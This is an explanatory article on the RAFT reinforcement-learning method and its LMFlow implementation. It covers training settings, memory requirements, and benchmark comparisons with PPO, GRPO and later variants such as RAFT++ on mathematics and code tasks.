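The RAFT team added demonstrations of the image experiments to LMFlow, alongside the code for language models. All seven people who wrote the paper *LMFlow* (Diao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) also worked on RAFT. The project announced RAFT on 10 April 2023, three days before the first draft of the RAFT paper, according to its news list as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

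LMFlow is meant to let people adapt open language models without a large computing cluster. Diao and colleagues say that a LLaMA-7B model "comparable to ChatGPT" on medicine takes five hours to train on one Nvidia 3090, a gaming graphics card. The comparison is somewhat generous. Their model averaged 56.5 on three sets of medical questions, against 55.2 for ChatGPT, but its training questions came from two of those sets. On the third, it scored 44.5 and ChatGPT scored 57.0.

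Memory is the main obstacle on such hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or about 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, and a 3090 has 24. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 2 bytes each, or about 14 gigabytes, and the trainable matrices add little. LMFlow also supports QLoRA, which compresses the frozen weights further. On machines with several GPUs, it uses DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library that can split the weights, gradients and optimizer data among them. RAFT benefits from all of these because its training step is supervised fine-tuning.

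The toolkit covers four stages, and users can take the ones they need:

1. Domain adaptation continues the model's original training on raw text from a field such as medicine.
2. Task adaptation trains it for a particular job, such as summarising or translating.
3. Instruction tuning uses questions or instructions paired with answers.
4. RLHF comes last, and RAFT belongs here.

The data go into files in JSON, a common plain-text format. Each file contains its type, followed by a list of examples. In a "text only" file, each example is a single passage, which suits the first stage. In a "text2text" file, each example has an input and an output.

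### A RAFT run

A full run starts with supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training, and only then comes RAFT itself. For the LLaMA-7B experiments, the RAFT paper gives these settings:

| Stage | Data | Learning rate | Passes | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 112,000 preferred replies | 0.00002 | 1 | 32 |
| Reward model | Human comparisons | 0.000005 | 1 | 16 |
| RAFT | Best reply to each of 2,048 prompts per round | 0.00002 | 2 per round | – |

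Before training the reward model on comparisons, the team fine-tuned the reward model's base model on the preferred replies for two passes.

The command for the last stage is `./scripts/run_raft_align.sh`. By default, the version described in the paper trains GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on IMDB film reviews. This needs little compute, so it is a useful way to check an installation before starting a larger run. To train LLaMA instead, the user sets the script's `--model_name_or_path` option to the path of a downloaded copy. Adding `--use_lora 1` turns on LoRA.

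Behind the script is a class called RaftAligner. According to the project's documentation, OptimalScale's *lmflow.pipeline.raft_aligner*, it takes three groups of arguments, which correspond to the parts of the algorithm as follows:

| Part of RAFT | Arguments in LMFlow |
|---|---|
| The model that generates and then learns | ModelArguments |
| The dataset that supplies the prompts | DatasetArguments |
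| The settings for the alignment itself | RaftAlignerArguments |

Changing the model or the prompts doesn't require rewriting the training loop. Dong and colleagues expect that speculative decoding could speed up the slow generation step two- to threefold with some models. In this technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. LMFlow supports speculative decoding for inference.

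The LMFlow paper also has a table of RAFT and PPO results on HH-RLHF. Its figures are identical to the RAFT paper's, so they come from the same experiment and don't independently confirm the results.

On 9 July 2025, the LMFlow developers released a major update that greatly streamlined the code and added full support for Accelerate, Hugging Face's library for running training on different hardware. According to the project notice reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the previous version is available as v0.0.10. Since the commands in the RAFT paper date from 2023, v0.0.10 is the safer choice for repeating its experiments.

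RAFT also has its own official repository, RLHFlow/RAFT, for people who want the algorithm without the rest of the toolkit. The method is also called "iterative best-of-n fine-tuning" and "rejection sampling fine-tuning" in the repository's description, and these names are useful when searching for later work on it.

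## Later tests on mathematics and code, 2024 to 2026

The reward models of 2023 made mistakes, so it was hard to tell whether a higher score meant better answers. Rewards are simpler in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one, or run its code against tests, and return 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. These verifiable rewards became standard for training models to reason, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, in January 2025. Many other groups adopted GRPO, and RAFT became a common baseline, usually under the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

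Rewards of 1 and 0 remove RAFT's original ranking problem, because a 1 means the same thing for every prompt, but they also create ties. If five of eight answers are correct, all five have the highest reward, and later versions of RAFT often train on all of them. If none is correct, these versions skip the prompt. A checker can still reward a bad argument that ends in the right number.

### The first comparisons

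Ahmadian and colleagues found in 2024 that RLOO beat both RAFT and PPO, in tests that still used learned rewards for human preferences. Averaged over three pairings of model and dataset, RLOO's win rate against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4, was 61.3% with two samples per prompt and 61.9% with four. RAFT's win rates were 56.1% and 59.5%, and PPO's was about 43%. Under a strong KL penalty, RAFT reached a lower reward than RLOO despite moving further from the starting model.

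Selection did better on school mathematics. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They used expert iteration, drawing 96 answers per question and fine-tuning on the correct ones after removing duplicates. The 7-billion-parameter model then solved about 48% of the test problems, against 46% for the best PPO variant and 41% before either kind of training. Each round sampled from the improved model but, unlike RAFT, restarted fine-tuning from the original pretrained model. They attribute the result to a lack of exploration, since PPO found few solutions beyond those the model could already produce and so gained little from its extra machinery.

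*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports the opposite for much smaller models. One 150-million-parameter model reached 60% on GSM8K with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compared two ways of training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers. Sampling answers from the current model performed about as well at first as using a fixed set from the initial model, then did clearly better. GRPO beat both, but it used a learned reward model, while the selection methods used only the correctness of the answer, so the comparison changes both the training method and the reward.

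### RAFT as a policy gradient

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. For K answers to a prompt, it estimates the gradient as

(1/K) Σ r_i ∇ log p(y_i | x).

When correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the wrong answers contribute nothing to the REINFORCE gradient. The gradient then equals the supervised fine-tuning gradient on the correct answers, up to a constant factor. RAFT's first step on a fresh batch therefore goes in the same direction as REINFORCE's, provided that RAFT keeps every correct answer and weights them equally. The equivalence no longer holds after that step, because the samples come from an outdated version of the model.

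With rewards of 1 and −1, wrong answers stay in the sum, and training lowers their probabilities. The expected gradient has the same direction as with rewards of 1 and 0, because the new reward is twice the old one minus 1, and subtracting a constant doesn't affect the expected gradient. But real batches contain only a few answers per prompt. Four wrong answers contribute nothing with rewards of 1 and 0, whereas with rewards of 1 and −1, training pushes down the probability of all four without directly pushing up that of a correct answer.

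GRPO gives each answer an advantage of (r − mean)/standard deviation, where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over its group. If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The table gives the weights for this and other groups of four, with the correct answer's weight first.

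| Correct answers | RAFT, keeping all correct | REINFORCE, rewards ±1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – / 0 | – / −1 | – / 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −1 | 1.73 / −0.58 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −1 | 0.58 / −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 / – | 1 / – | 0 / – |

RAFT puts three times as much total weight on the prompt with three correct answers as on the prompt with one, while GRPO gives the correct answers a total weight of 1.73 in both cases. GRPO also gives no weight to prompts that the model always solves, whereas RAFT keeps training on them.

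The number of correct answers that RAFT keeps per prompt therefore has a large effect on the balance between easy and hard prompts in the training data. With 16 samples per prompt, a prompt that the model solves 80% of the time supplies about 13 training examples on average, and one that it solves 5% of the time supplies 0.8. If RAFT keeps at most one correct answer per prompt, as the 2023 algorithm would, the averages are 1 and 0.56.

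### RAFT++

Wei Xiong and Hanze Dong, who led the original RAFT paper, returned to the method in April 2025. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with newer algorithms on a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current model generated four answers to each of 1,024 prompts, so this version of RAFT resamples from the updated model.

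The program then takes several gradient steps on each batch, during which the model moves away from the version that produced the samples. RAFT++ corrects for this with two devices from PPO. The first is an importance weight ρ for each token, which is its probability under the current model divided by its probability when sampled. The second is clipping, applied to ρ. For each token of a correct answer, RAFT++ maximises

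min(ρ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)).

Since RAFT++ trains only on correct answers, the clipped objective reduces to min(ρ, 1 + ε), and the lower limit never takes effect. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.50 when sampled stops contributing to the gradient for that batch once its probability reaches 0.60.

The scores below are average accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

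| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT nearly matches PPO on Qwen, and RAFT++ nearly matches GRPO. The paper's table has no margins of error, and a gap of 0.2 points could easily disappear or reverse in another training run. The researchers were testing a version of their own method, but they report tuning all the algorithms.

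RAFT with importance weights but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT, which is surprising because Ahmadian and colleagues could remove clipping from PPO without harm. Xiong and colleagues suggest that clipping is rarely needed, but that when it is, the ratios are large and can destabilise training.

RAFT++ is also less like supervised fine-tuning than the original RAFT is. With rewards of 1 and 0, its objective is the same as clipped REINFORCE's. It still differs from GRPO, mainly in how it treats wrong answers.

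### What do wrong answers contribute?

On Qwen, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed around iteration 100 and GRPO later overtook it. Policy entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO on both Qwen and LLaMA. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of variety, since a model that keeps producing similar answers rarely finds a new way to solve a problem. They tested this on LLaMA by raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets training raise the probability of unlikely tokens further. Entropy became steadier, and RAFT++ did better late in training.

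They also tested why GRPO outperforms REINFORCE, again using only the LLaMA model. Dropping prompts with only wrong answers gave REINFORCE its largest improvement in training reward. Dropping prompts with only correct answers had little effect, as did dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. They conclude that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from discarding the all-wrong prompts. RAFT discards them too, which would explain why the two methods score so closely. Such prompts are common for a weak model. If a model has a 13% chance of solving each problem, all four answers in a group of four will be wrong 57% of the time.

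One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Subtracting the group mean alone did not improve the reward, and it increased the distance from the initial model. It should have brought the same benefit, because it gives every answer in an all-wrong group a weight of zero. The ablation is good evidence that all-wrong prompts harm plain REINFORCE, but weaker evidence about what makes GRPO work.

Rewarding correct answers can reduce variety. Suppose a model uses a common correct method 60% of the time, a rare correct method 20% of the time and a wrong method 20% of the time. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.8. If the model chooses among the three methods by a softmax over scores, the expected gradient for each score is the method's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The gradient is 0.12 for the common correct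 method and 0.04 for the rare one, so the common method's score rises three times as much and its lead grows.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove a more general result in a simplified model that treats a chain of reasoning as a path through a tree, where some steps are likely and others rare. With exact expected gradients and no KL penalty, REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO and GRPO can all drive the probability of valid but rare paths towards zero. The trained model then fails on problems that only those paths solve. Rejecting easy questions and adding a KL penalty both help preserve the rare paths.

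The proof by Bu and colleagues uses a formula for RAFT that differs from the algorithm people run. The formula differentiates through the sampling as well as the log-probability, which gives each correct step of probability p a weight of 1 + log p. That weight is negative when p is below about 0.37, so the update would discourage unlikely correct steps. In practice, RAFT treats the samples as fixed. Its on-policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 then matches that of REINFORCE, which the theorem also covers, so the conclusion probably still holds for RAFT. Because the theorem applies to all four algorithms, it can't explain why RAFT++ lost entropy faster than GRPO. Bu and colleagues also caution against applying it directly to large models.

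### Larger gaps in tests by other groups

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained code verifiers, which are models that judge programs without running them. Each task presents two to five candidate solutions to a programming problem, exactly one of which passes every test, and the verifier has to pick it. Their RAFT drew 16 responses per prompt and resampled from the updated model after every gradient step. These are the average accuracies for models with 14 billion parameters:

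| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 32.1 |
| RAFT, all correct responses | 51.2 |
| RAFT++ | 60.4 |
| RAFT, at most five correct responses per prompt | 67.2 |
| GRPO | 80.5 |

The 16-point gain from the limit of five supports the argument about easy prompts. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that training on every correct response led to overfitting on easy examples. The limit also brings the method closer to the 2023 algorithm, although they don't report results for a limit of one. If RAFT++ also took only one step per batch, every importance weight would equal 1 and clipping would have no effect, so something else would have to explain its nine-point gain over plain RAFT.

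The best RAFT variant trailed GRPO by about 12.6 points on average across three model sizes. At the two larger sizes, its training reward levelled off or fell while GRPO's kept rising. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute this to RAFT not training on wrong answers. However, their GRPO also had a small KL penalty, a wider upper clipping limit and a penalty for overlong answers, which may explain part of the gap. At 14 billion parameters, RAFT used about a third as much compute per step and came within 1.6 points of GRPO on lists where the wrong programs were nearly correct.

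Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO on a synthetic counting task. Each problem specifies a range of integers, how to filter and transform them, and a result to compute, such as a count or a sum. Chaudhry registered the hypotheses before training Qwen3-4B with LoRA, using three random seeds per condition. Chaudhry used a 27-run search to find good settings for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but used a single recipe for GRPO.

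The main selection runs resembled RAFT much less than those in *Aletheia* did. They drew 192 answers per prompt from the initial model and never resampled. The curated set contains 73 prompts that the initial model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts.

| Training prompts | Selection | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
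| 73 curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The initial model scored 67.3, so a single round of selection barely changed its accuracy. GRPO drew more samples on the curated prompts, but its lead was similar on the other two sets, where both methods drew the same number.

After seeing the main results, Chaudhry added an experiment on the curated prompts with three rounds of selection, sampling from the improved model in the second and third. Accuracy rose to 70.1, which closed about 30% of the gap. Of the selection runs, this is the closest to RAFT, but it refreshed its samples only three times, against 300 for GRPO. The gain of 3.2 points is also not much larger than the 2.3 points by which a model's score could change when Chaudhry evaluated it on another machine.

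Selection scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the full mixed set. Chaudhry had predicted that curated prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage, because GRPO learns nothing from groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. The abundance of easy examples may partly explain the result. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers from the mixed set came from hard prompts, and selection did not limit how many correct answers it kept per prompt. Most of GRPO's gain with the mixed and curated sets came from hard test problems.

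GRPO leads because it makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the initial model solved 98% of them at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

Xiong and colleagues resampled in every iteration and drew on hundreds of thousands of problems, whereas Chaudhry used at most 100 prompts. As Chaudhry points out, the two results are therefore compatible. *Aletheia* poses more of a problem for RAFT, because resampling after every step did not close the gap there.

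### Better use of samples

Several of RAFT's original researchers also worked on GVM-RAFT (GVM is short for gradient variance minimisation). *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) treats the reasoning between a question and its answer as a hidden variable. RAFT then resembles expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden variables and updating the model. Sampling correct chains of reasoning corresponds to the estimation step, and fine-tuning on them corresponds to the update.

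In this framework, the goal is to maximise the logarithm of the model's success rate on each prompt. This gives hard prompts more weight than maximising the success rate itself, and it means averaging over a prompt's correct answers instead of adding them up. The average is noisy when there are few correct answers. If prompt i has success rate s_i and receives n_i samples, and G_i measures the size of the gradients from its correct answers, the variance is at most

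Σ G_i² / (s_i n_i).

For a fixed total number of samples, this bound is smallest when n_i is proportional to G_i/√s_i. If two prompts have equal G and success rates of 64% and 4%, splitting 40 samples equally between them yields 12.8 and 0.8 correct answers on average. Following the formula gives the first prompt 8 samples and the second 32, which yields 5.1 and 1.3 correct answers and lowers the bound by 26%. An extra term reduces the allocation for prompts that the model almost never solves, which would otherwise use up the samples.

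The current model first generates some pilot answers to estimate s and G, and the program updates the allocation every ten steps. Training uses RAFT++ with fresh samples from the current model. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GVM-RAFT++ learned two to four times faster than RAFT++ and averaged 39.6 on five benchmarks, against 36.4 for RAFT++. The speed-up is measured in update steps, so it excludes the compute used to generate pilot answers. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the final averages were almost equal, at 49.13 and 49.06. The same allocation raised GRPO's average on the smaller model from 38.1 to 40.4, so GRPO stayed slightly ahead of RAFT++.

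*Beyond Correctness* (2025) filters correct answers by the quality of their reasoning, which partly addresses the problem of right answers reached through bad arguments. RAFT++ with this filter beat ordinary RAFT++, even when the ordinary version had a larger sampling budget.

Failed attempts can also contain useful work, particularly for coding agents, which may take many steps before submitting a solution. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to mark the wrong steps in a failed attempt. During training, the agent still sees those steps as context but learns only from the others, including any that recover from an error. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, dropping failed attempts improved the success rate by 2.4%, while keeping their good steps improved it by 3.7%, to 32.2%. The method is a distillation recipe without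 RAFT's repeated rounds, but the same filter could fit between RAFT's scoring and fine-tuning steps.
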